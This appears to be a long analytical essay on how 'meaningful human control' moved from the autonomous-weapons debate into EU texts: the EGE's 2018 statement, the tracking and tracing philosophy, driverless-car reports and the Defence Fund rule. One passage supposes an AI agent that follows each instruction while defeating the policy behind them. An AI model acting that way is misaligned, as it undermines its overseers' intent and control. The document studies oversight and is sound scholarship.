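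The group's third example was software such as trading programs, voice assistants and the recommender systems of online platforms. It noted that many such systems run without external human control. Its questions about them, however, were whether people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine and whether there should be limits on what a system may suggest to someone. The EGE asked what meaningful human control is, and how to bring it about, only in relation to weapons.

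### The definition without its military clause

The statement explains the principle in one sentence. A nearly identical sentence appears in the paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, published on 28 February 2018, nine days before the date on the statement.

| | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 28 February | EGE, 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "humans not computers and their algorithms" | "humans - and not computers and their algorithms" |
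| Control | "should ultimately remain in control of" | "should ultimately remain in control" |
| Responsibility | "and thus morally responsible for" | "and thus be morally responsible" |
| Over what | "relevant decisions about (lethal) military operations" | (nothing) |
| Source given | Article 36, *Killing by Machine*, 2015 | "NGO Article 36, 2015" |

The two sentences are so similar, with the same footnote and a shared author, that there is little doubt they are connected, even though the EGE did not cite the paper. The sentence most likely went from the paper into the statement, since journal review normally takes some time and the EGE finished its manuscript only in March. This direction is slightly less certain than the connection itself, because van den Hoven could have drafted both texts over the same months. According to the paper, van den Hoven first conceived the approach and Santoni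 de Sio led the writing.

The EGE credits the idea to Article 36 in a footnote, but the wording probably comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They introduced the sentence as a synthesis of the ethical concerns in the legal and political debate, and cited Article 36 for it. The campaign group's lists of 2013 and 2016 concern information, human action and accountability, and do not contrast humans with "computers and their algorithms".

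The EGE's version keeps humans in control but no longer specifies what they control. In 2013, Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, which set a fairly strict test of how often a person has to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened this to relevant decisions about military operations. A hospital could not tell from the EGE's version whether a doctor must approve each diagnosis that a program suggests, or whether it is enough for management to decide which program to buy.

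The EGE turned a rule for weapons into a general rule by deleting the military clause, and did not draw attention to the change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had argued openly for such an extension in their paper, but the EGE left their argument out of its statement. They held that human control and accountability deserve protection wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake, and that road accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data may affect people's lives as much as military operations do. This is a better reason for extending the rule than the similarity between military and civilian software, because it depends on what people stand to lose. It would also limit the rule's reach, since a program that recommends films puts much less at stake than one that recommends surgery.

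The paper more openly concedes another weakness, that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what the principle means, and devotes most of its pages to supplying one.

### A quotation from a report on policing

In its survey of existing initiatives, the EGE wrongly stated that "a majority of the High Contracting Parties", the member states of the CCW, had endorsed a principle of meaningful human control. It quoted the principle as "Autonomous Weapons Systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited" and cited "General Assembly UN, 2016".

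The quotation is genuine, but it comes from a report on policing by two UN special rapporteurs, not from a state. The report is Kiai and Heyns's (2016) *Joint report* on the proper management of assemblies (UN document A/HRC/31/66). Maina Kiai was the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, and Christof Heyns the one on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The Human Rights Council had asked them for practical recommendations on handling demonstrations, strikes, processions and similar gatherings. The EGE's quotation matches the opening of paragraph 67(f) word for word, apart from two capital letters. That paragraph is in a list of recommendations on the use of force, directly after one that rules out automatic firearms in the policing of assemblies.

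The EGE left out the rest of the sentence, in which Kiai and Heyns added that remotely controlled force "should only ever be used with the greatest caution". A few pages earlier, they had explained that remote-controlled weapons were becoming available for policing crowds and that they wanted officers to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

The heading on the report's first page explains the source that the EGE gave. The report is a Human Rights Council document, and like the Council's other documents it has "General Assembly" printed at the top, as Kiai and Heyns' original of 4 February 2016 shows. The heading identifies the UN organ to which the Council belongs and does not mean that the Assembly adopted the text. The rapporteurs had held consultation meetings with governments, the last attended by 54 states, but the recommendations were the rapporteurs'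 own.

It is harder to establish how the sentence came to be presented as a decision of the CCW. One possible source is a news item from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *UN rapporteurs call for ban*. It quoted the sentence with the same cut, ending at "prohibited", and added that Heyns would address the CCW's next meeting on autonomous weapons in April. A quick reader could have merged the two facts. This remains a guess, because anyone interested in autonomous weapons might have ended the quotation at that comma.

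By then, CCW members had agreed only to keep talking. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that in December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 and report back. They also welcomed the informal discussions of the previous three years and took note of the chairpersons' reports, which the chairpersons had submitted "under their own responsibility". The declaration and the decisions contain no ban. EU governments had not expected one; before the conference, the Council of the European Union (2016) had hoped only that it would lead to a group of experts. Article 36, the organisation that coined the phrase, also reported no ban in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016), only that discussions would continue on a more formal footing.

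The numbers do not support the EGE either. The convention had 123 members in December 2016, so a majority would have been at least 62. In November 2017, 19 countries supported a ban, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017). That month the members decided that the experts should meet twice more in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). Van den Hoven also had an older figure available from a Human Rights Watch overview that he and Santoni de Sio quoted. It reported that by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban, and cautioned that not all states embraced the concept of meaningful human control.

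The EGE seems to have taken support for human control as support for a ban. It would have been correct to claim only that human control had wide support. Dozens of states had affirmed the importance of "meaningful or appropriate or adequate human control" over the critical functions of weapons, as Reaching Critical Will reported, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (April 2016) described "emerging agreement" that the issue should be central to the discussions. Human Rights Watch had argued that a state that wants to ban fully autonomous weapons is in effect requiring meaningful human control. The converse does not hold, because a government can promise to keep humans in control and still refuse to sign a prohibition.

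The mistake does not weaken the EGE's moral argument, which rests on the nature of persons rather than on international agreements. It does make the principle look much better established than it was. Readers in Brussels would have concluded that most of the world's military powers had accepted meaningful human control as a condition for weapons, and that extending it to civilian machines was a small step. In the real source, from 2016, Kiai and Heyns extended the phrase from the battlefield to the policing of demonstrations, two years before the EGE applied it to AI in general.

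### Control in the nine principles

The statement ends with nine principles: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security, safety and bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. None of them contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" occurs in them only once, in the principle on privacy, where the EGE mentions a debate about a new right to "meaningful human contact". Weapons come up only in the principle on security, which includes a warning about the "dual use and weaponisation of AI".

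The EGE wrote most about control under the principle of autonomy, where it said that human freedom translates into "human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about" these systems. This reverses the order in the earlier definition, in which people remain in control and are therefore responsible, and the EGE did not explain why. The two are compatible if the definition describes when it is fair to hold people responsible, while the principle requires them to keep control because they will be held responsible anyway.

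The principle also requires systems to respect people's ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions to them". Catelijne Muller had used a similar phrase, "if, when and how", to explain "human-in-command" for the EESC in May 2017. The EGE did not cite the EESC, and the wording is common enough that two drafters could have arrived at it independently.

Finally, systems must be transparent and predictable, since otherwise users could not "intervene or terminate them if they would consider this morally required". Predictability, transparency and timely intervention were all on Roff and Moyes's list from the weapons debate, and van den Hoven knew their briefing paper, because he and Santoni de Sio cited it in their article. But the Parliament had also asked for a kill switch, in an annex to its robotics resolution, and the EGE cited the committee report on which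 that resolution was based. The demand for predictability probably came from the weapons debate, while the word "terminate" could have come from either that debate or the Parliament.

The EGE gave the power to terminate a system to the user operating it, as in the weapons debate, whereas Riek and Howard had meant their kill switch for the people who face a robot. The principle of dignity protects people on the receiving end in a different way. Under it, the EGE wanted limits on how algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge, and legal limits on letting people believe that a machine is a human being, but neither gives them a way to stop the system.

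The principle of responsibility requires that AI serve the social and environmental good, as determined by democratic deliberation, and that researchers and developers take precautions against misuse. Oddly, the question of who answers for a machine's mistakes comes under the rule of law instead, where the EGE asked governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable for damage. The argument from the first half of the statement, that people can be responsible only for what they control, is thus split between two principles and no longer easy to recognise.

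The EGE gave no reason for leaving the phrase out. It may have done so because it presented the principles as based on the EU treaties and the Charter, where a slogan from a disarmament campaign has no obvious place. The omission affected anyone who worked from the principles alone, as the High-Level Expert Group partly did. In a March 2018 press release, reposted by Wired-Gov, the Commission announced that its new experts would draft guidelines "building on the recent statement" by the EGE. The nine principles those experts received included human control as part of human autonomy, without the footnote to Article 36.

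A more recent EGE statement, of 8 September 2026, deals with "neuro-AI", systems that developers build from data about the brain and nervous system. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group now looks beyond individual devices to the infrastructures through which companies and researchers collect, process and reuse such data. None of the five recommendations in that summary concerns a person's ability to supervise or stop a system. One does use the word "control", but it refers to control over people. The EGE wants to protect individuals against "disproportionate control" when others use their neurodata, or inferences from it, in important decisions.

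## The philosophical account behind the statement

The EGE most likely took its one-sentence definition from a paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who used it only as a starting point. It was unclear what the principle required of a designer, so they proposed two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing. They began with weapons but meant the conditions to apply to autonomous systems in general, and by 2020 the tracing condition had appeared in an expert report on driverless cars for the European Commission.

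### Why a place in the loop is not enough

Like Roff and Moyes, the two philosophers denied that pressing a button when a machine prompts it is control. They added that people can have real influence over a machine without controlling it, because they misjudge what it can do or are unable to react properly in the circumstances.

Experts on weapons also disagreed about what would be enough for human control. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell wanted a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, which is close to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. Mark Roorda thought NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep a weapon under control even if nobody was operating it when it fired. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought such proposals were difficult to judge without a theory of what control is.

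### Guidance control

They found their theory in the debate about free will, where philosophers ask how people can be responsible for actions that have causes in their genes, upbringing and circumstances. Libertarians in this debate believe that responsibility requires a special human power to escape those causes. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even if their actions have a full causal explanation. The two authors took no side in the general debate, but compatibilism suited their purpose. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might seem to end human responsibility for it, a conclusion that compatibilists do not have to accept.

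The account uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's compatibilist theory from 1998. It holds that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the decision process that led to the action. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism and require two things of it.

The mechanism must be at least moderately responsive to reasons. This means that a person using it who had a strong reason to act differently would, in a wide enough range of circumstances, recognise that reason and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that they ought to go out, but be unable to. They are excused because their mechanism does not turn the reason into action.

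The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as their method and cannot blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing may still respond to reasons, but the mechanism is not their own because somebody else put it there.

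Fischer and Ravizza described a mechanism within one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to include machines, drawing on philosophers who argue that the mind itself extends into the tools people use. On this view, a drone, its software and its crew form part of the process by which a commander decides and acts. The extension makes it much less clear whose mechanism it is, because a mind belongs to one person, whereas designers, programmers and commanders all have a share in a weapon system.

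### Tracking

The tracking condition extends to machines the idea of responding to reasons. A system meets the condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the system's effects.

The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. The paper's example is a television viewer who leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee. The viewer returns, sees Roger Federer serve for the match, and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer was right and had good grounds but did not know, because they would have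 believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Applied to a military system that checks a target for children, this gives two requirements:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Because of the word "would", a good test record is not enough to meet this requirement. The paper describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and then sorted new photographs without error. It relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Systems that work with probabilities can still meet the requirement, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be for their purpose.

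A system must respond to people's reasons as well as to facts. If a commander's reasons for an attack changed, or a new fact gave the commander reason to hold fire, the system's behaviour would have to change too. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that van den Hoven co-wrote, compares this to a thermometer, in which the mercury tracks the temperature and not the humidity. In the same sense, a person who always takes the better-paid job tracks money rather than the work itself.

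### Tracing

Tracing replaces the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. It is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes. The driver is still responsible, because the crash traces back to their earlier decision to drink when they knew they would be driving.

Machines complicate this because they involve more people. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can steer the aircraft out of danger faster than a pilot can react. The pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be to blame if the system later leaves them no way to avoid a collision. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of these people failed, that person may be responsible instead. Designers must not make the pilot's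 check impossible or unduly difficult.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

For a weapon to be under meaningful human control, the same person must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its use. In the paper's example, the programmers know the weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends any harm, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person has all the necessary understanding, although it exists within the organisation.

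### A weapon with an operator, and one without

Suppose a weapon circles over a town and marks vehicles as targets, and an operator must approve each strike within two seconds. The operator sees a box on a screen and presses the button. The tracking condition requires that the weapon and operator together would hold fire if the vehicle were an ambulance. They would do so only if the software recognised ambulances, because the operator has no time to contribute anything. The operator also does not understand how the software goes wrong, so the tracing condition fails unless somebody further up the chain meets it. The two conditions explain why such an operator is not in control and why adding a person to a process may change nothing.

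Suppose a warship's gun shoots down incoming missiles without anyone approving the shots. The captain understands its sensors, switches it on only in open sea when no friendly aircraft are nearby, and expects to be held responsible for what it hits. The gun could count as under human control because the captain has restricted it to circumstances in which it does what the captain has reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the event in space or time.

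"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" questions Roorda's confidence in existing procedures. It cites Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require a general to assess all this, but the general may still be unable to do so. People who rely on computers for decisions may also feel less responsible for the results. The paper concluded in 2018 that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, though a future one might be.

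That conclusion abandons Article 36's central demand, a new human decision for every attack, which the philosophers considered neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An opponent of autonomous weapons could fairly complain that the theory turns an argument for banning them into a list of improvements to make.

The theory also implies that an attack can be under meaningful human control and still be a crime. To gain an advantage, a commander may deliberately use a weapon they know cannot comply with the law of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this uncomfortable result and hold that control is necessary for a system to be morally good but does not guarantee it.

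### A car with a driver, and one without

The civilian counterpart of the button-pusher is the driver of a partly automated car. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021) uses the fatal accidents involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 as examples. In both, the car met a situation it could not handle, and the person supposed to take over did not do so in time. Researchers had largely predicted such accidents. In one simulator study, drivers had two seconds to react to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none kept the car on the road.

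Santoni de Sio doubted that the drivers had meaningful control, because they had little ability to make the car do what they intended. The cars' behaviour responded better to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had put automated driving on the road without ensuring a safe handover, and in this sense they had more control than the drivers. Tracing can fail here much as it did with the weapon, if the engineers know the car's limits but consider the driver responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car.

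A car with no driver might do better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested that it should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes a few unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. It need not respond to the laws of war or the ethics of nursing, which are not relevant on a road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still meet the standard if it drove in a separate lane. The designer's task therefore includes the road as well as the car. For tracing, it also includes training, licensing, and some research into whether people can and will do what the system requires of them.

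### The Commission's expert report of 2020

The account reached a Commission publication through Santoni de Sio, one of its authors, who was rapporteur for a group of 14 independent experts chaired by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon. After a year's work for the Commission, the group made 20 recommendations on driverless vehicles in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The Commission published the report on 18 September 2020 (Connected Automated Driving, *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published*, 2020), but the views in it are the experts' own.

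Recommendation 19, on blame, restates the tracing condition. Under it, policymakers and companies should ensure that there is always at least one person in the chain of design, development, control, regulation and use with "sufficient power, knowledge, and expertise about the system". That person must also be aware that others may blame them, morally or legally, if something goes wrong. An endnote cites the 2018 paper. The citation, close paraphrase and shared author make this one of the best-documented borrowings in the European texts. The recommendation does not mention weapons, so a reader would have to follow the endnote to learn that the idea came from a debate about them.

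Bonnefon and colleagues also concluded that companies should not deploy technology that the people available cannot manage, and that nobody should shift the blame for a crash onto a user who had only a split second to take over, which they called scapegoating. Recommendation 18 adds that somebody must be able to explain every action of a vehicle by reference to the choices of at least one person, even if no particular human action caused it. Its endnote cites a later paper on meaningful human control by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio.

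The link with tracking is looser. The experts named three options for a car that could avoid an accident only by breaking a traffic rule: change the rule, hand the decision to a human, or let the car break the rule and justify this afterwards. A year later Santoni de Sio, the group's rapporteur, described all three as ways of designing for meaningful human control, since the car would respond, respectively, to the reasons of the legislator, to those of the driver or supervisor, or to the principles that would guide a responsible human. If the legislator acts for the citizens, the citizens might even have control. He warned that his interpretation did not necessarily reflect the whole group's view.

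### Is it still too vague?

The most common complaint about the account is that it did not solve the problem it set out to solve. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, wrote that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems, and that attempts to apply it have been diverging. Simeon Calvert works at Delft himself, so this criticism comes from an insider. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found no universally accepted definition and considered the concept "more as a control philosophy than a specific, actionable theory". They wrongly credit the two Delft philosophers with introducing meaningful human control in their introduction, but correctly name Article 36 later in the paper.

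The most developed reply comes from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who turned the two conditions into four properties:

- The system has an explicit domain, defined in moral as well as technical terms, and the AI stays inside it. A hammer can injure a person but ought to be used on nails, and designers should specify both kinds of limit.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the task.
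- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One test case is a program that scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in a video interview. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicant receives an explanation of the score. Under the third property, it would be wrong to hold a recruiter fully responsible for rejections they can neither examine nor overrule. This requirement is clear enough to act on, but defining the moral domain is harder because somebody must decide what, if anything, the employer may legitimately look for in a face.

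### Whose reasons count?

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons but does not specify whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conceded that people could accept this condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow. As Calvert describes, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a scale that runs from a driver's reasons for a manoeuvre at the proximal end to the values and norms of society at the distal end. The scale helps a designer list the reasons that might be relevant, but it does not determine which should prevail when a driver wants to hurry and the law requires the car to slow down.

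*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. It points out that proximal tracking can be perfect while distal tracking fails. An agent might follow every instruction from an employee and still defeat the policy those instructions were meant to serve.

The same paper discusses the view that the relevant reasons are normative, meaning the reasons people ought to have and not merely the ones that move them. This contradicts the 2018 treatment of the criminal commander, whose weapon counted as controlled because it served the commander's actual reasons. If only good reasons count, the weapon was out of control even though it did exactly what the commander wanted. The 2018 answer seems better for a theory of responsibility, since it does not give the commander an excuse. But under that answer,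 describing a weapon as "under meaningful human control" offers no assurance to the people it is aimed at.

### What does "control" add?

A driverless car that obeys the traffic code responds to the legislator's reasons, but it sounds odd to say that parliament controls the car. Control usually implies that somebody could change what is happening. If tracking needs no such person, a critic may say that tracking describes a well-designed machine and that the word "control" adds nothing.

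Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracing partly answers this objection, because they said it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. But their formal definition requires only understanding. An engineer who knows that a car is dangerous, and expects to share the blame, would satisfy it even if managers ignored every warning. Later versions close this gap. The 2020 recommendation added "power", Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added ability and authority, and the AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have authority as well as competence.

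### Attempts to measure it

Delft researchers have also tried to score tracing. Calvert describes a model that divides automated driving into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and estimates how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Designs can be compared by their scores, but the scores depend on the judgments used to produce them.

In 2025, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the method identifies failures of control, such as gaps between what users expect and what the car does, but does not produce a compliance score. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues objected that earlier interview questions had not been designed to measure meaningful human control, and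 ran an experiment designed to measure it.

Twenty-four drivers in a simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, pushing on the wheel gave the driver full control until shortly after they stopped pushing. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, felt responsible and felt that the car understood their intentions.

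The more the automation's steering conflicted with the drivers' own, the less the drivers felt understood. They disliked a wheel that resisted them and responded well to gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go. Steering data may therefore reveal some failures of control without anyone asking the driver.

The ratings, however, mostly measure how drivers feel. A driver could feel understood by a car that would fail on the next unfamiliar road, just as the wolf classifier did well until it had to classify a husky in the snow. The ratings are better evidence for tracing, because that condition partly requires people to realise they are responsible. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from the university community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general. They also studied only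 the driver, whereas Santoni de Sio had attributed more of the control in the Tesla and Uber accidents to manufacturers and regulators, whom a driving simulator cannot test.

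## The Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the defence fund rule

In September 2018, six months after the EGE applied "meaningful human control" to AI in general, the European Parliament adopted the phrase for weapons, its original subject. By 2021 the phrase was in the binding EU regulation on funding for military research. Its route through the Parliament is easy to trace because the political groups published competing drafts and at least one of them listed its sources in detail.

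### A ban on strikes "without human intervention"

The Parliament had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons in February 2014, in a resolution about armed drones, which a person flies remotely. Members were mainly worried about killings outside the international legal framework. They adopted the resolution by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). The European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution* (2014) lists among its requests a ban on "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". The campaign Stop Killer Robots believed this was the first time the Parliament had asked for such a ban.

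Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" ten months earlier, but the Parliament did not use it. The Parliament's 2014 test was whether a human intervenes at all, so a weapon would pass if someone pressed a button whenever the machine prompted them. Roff and Moyes later wrote that this does not count as control. The Parliament's wording is closer to that of Human Rights Watch, which used "fully autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop.

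On 5 July 2018, members of the European Parliament voted 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, to call for urgent negotiations on a ban on weapons "that lack human control over the use of force", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. Two months later they used the phrase "meaningful human control".

### What the Parliament asked for in September 2018

According to the Greens/EFA press release *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, the Greens had pressed the other groups for months to hold a debate. They wanted a common EU position, an international ban on autonomous weapons, and a guarantee that no money from the planned European Defence Fund would go into them. Six groups, ranging from the left to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Eurosceptic EFDD, tabled a joint text. The Parliament adopted it on 12 September by 566 votes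 to 47, with 73 abstentions.

According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), members defined LAWS as weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The category ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that could decide whom, when and where to fight. Members asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, and the national governments to agree on a common position before the CCW's meeting that November, one that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment". Conn (2018) quoted those words in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Roff and Moyes's work. The Parliament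 also wanted negotiations to start on a binding treaty prohibiting LAWS.

This formula is more specific than the EGE's, which did not say what humans were supposed to control. The words "individual targets" partly restore Article 36's "over individual attacks", and may be stricter, since Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several target objects. The words "including during deployment" rule out the view that careful programming beforehand is enough. The Dutch government held roughly that view at the time.

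The definition nevertheless depends heavily on the word "meaningful". Under it, a weapon that picks its own targets is not a LAWS if human control over it is meaningful, so the ban could cover a great many weapons or almost none. Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a critical note for the French think tank IRIS, called this a "real trick" that lets the EU shrink any restriction. The wording does have this effect, but "trick" suggests that somebody intended it, and the campaigners who wanted the widest possible ban had used the same words.

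### The sources behind the wording

The resolution begins with a list of documents that the Parliament took into account. As quoted in CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the list includes an open letter of July 2015 from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, another of August 2017 from 116 company founders, and a pledge by 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use such weapons. CHAI is a centre for AI safety research in California, and some of its people were among those cited. The 2015 letter is very probably the one in which Moyes noticed the phrase "meaningful human control", so it may be one way the phrase reached the Parliament.

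The resolution also drew on a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur. The EGE had mistaken a different report of his, on policing, for a decision of the CCW. According to the University of Pretoria (2018), where he taught law, Heyns had called for a moratorium because fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to judge proportionality and robots could not be held accountable for unlawful killings. The university counted his research among the resolution's main sources, though it had an obvious interest in crediting him.

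The Greens' own draft, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), cited the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and listed Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Amnesty International as members of the campaign. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", but the draft did not credit it with the phrase. It also did not cite the EGE's statement from six months earlier. The Greens seem to have drawn on the campaign and the Geneva talks directly, rather than through the EGE.

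In their motion, the Greens cited the EESC's opinion of May 2017, which they described as a call for a human-in-command approach to AI and for a ban on autonomous weapons. The EESC had never connected these two demands. The Greens used its opinion to support a weapons ban, so borrowing between the two debates also went from civilian AI to weapons.

The adopted formula seems to combine two drafts. In the Dutch version of their motion, the Greens asked for human control over "critical functions" but used "meaningful" only before "human intervention", in the paragraph on the ban. The EPP's motion has "meaningful human control" but does not mention critical functions. The joint text has both phrases. Other groups also tabled motions, and one of those could already have contained the whole formula.

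### The centre-right's definition of "meaningful"

In the EPP's draft, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for "meaningful" control, which the Parliament's final definition lacks. Control over a lethal weapon would count as meaningful if it enabled the operator to change the system's task or "to terminate an engagement" in order to comply with the law of war.

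This amounts to a veto. Suppose a drone circles over an area, picks a vehicle and attacks unless its operator calls it off. The drone would pass the EPP's test but fail Article 36's 2013 list, because nobody started the attack with a positive action or needed to know why the drone chose that vehicle. The EPP did not require the operator to have information about the target or enough time to use the veto. Human Rights Watch's warning about nominal supervision applies to such a weapon.

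The EPP's definition of autonomy was narrower still, covering only weapons specifically designed to modify their own logic, disregard their original task and change their rules of engagement without human involvement. Armies are unlikely to buy weapons designed to disregard their original task, so a ban on this category would restrict governments very little. The group also warned that the EU could lose a technological edge through "too many self-imposed restrictions" if other powers did not accept similar rules.

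The draft defended autonomous weapons but also called for safeguards. Gahler and colleagues asked for provisions on meaningful human control in the common position, and for rigorous legal and ethical training for operators. They wanted human operators to decide whether a weapon engaged an aircraft with people on board, which is stricter than their general test.

The resolution kept parts of the EPP's draft. The official summary repeats almost exactly the EPP's statement that "human involvement and oversight" are central to lethal decisions, and its assurance that EU forces operate no LAWS. Santopinto notes that the resolution also kept autonomous anti-air systems outside the definition, as the EPP had proposed. The summary omits the EPP's test for "meaningful" and its warning about restrictions, and it uses the definition of LAWS based on critical functions, but the EPP still tabled the joint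 text.

### Mogherini's four points

Mogherini told the Parliament the day before the vote that the debate might look like one about "science fiction" but was not (Psaledakis, 2018). *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives her position in four points. International law applies to all weapons. Humans must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons they use, and remain accountable for decisions over life and death. The CCW is the right forum. Because the technology also has civilian uses, weapons policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

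The diplomatic service wrote that the Parliament's resolution reflected this position, which is true of human control and accountability. However, the four points do not include a ban or a treaty, and the governments Mogherini was speaking for disagreed about both. The points also call for "control" without the word "meaningful". Her second point is firmer than the Parliament's formula in one respect, because it requires humans to make the decision as well as control the weapon. Her fourth point treats the technology shared by weapons and civilian AI as a reason to protect civilian AI from weapons policy, the reverse of the EGE's reasoning.

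### How the Parliament obtained the funding rule

In the September resolution, the Parliament recalled the position it had taken that March on an earlier defence industry programme and promised to take a similar position on the European Defence Fund. The fund pays for joint military research and development by companies from different countries. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), as it now stands, sets the fund's budget at about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027.

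Article 10(6) of that regulation bars funding for anything that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they select and engage targets in "strikes against humans". Early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes" may still receive funding.

*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) traces how this wording developed. Anna Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote it in a personal capacity. Article 36 published the paper and Richard Moyes edited it, so Turek's enthusiasm for the clause is unsurprising, but the successive texts she quotes are a matter of record.

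| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's first amendment | Regulation of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the law | Recital | Article | Article 10(6) |
| What the weapon lacks | "any human control" | "meaningful human control" | "the possibility for meaningful human control" |
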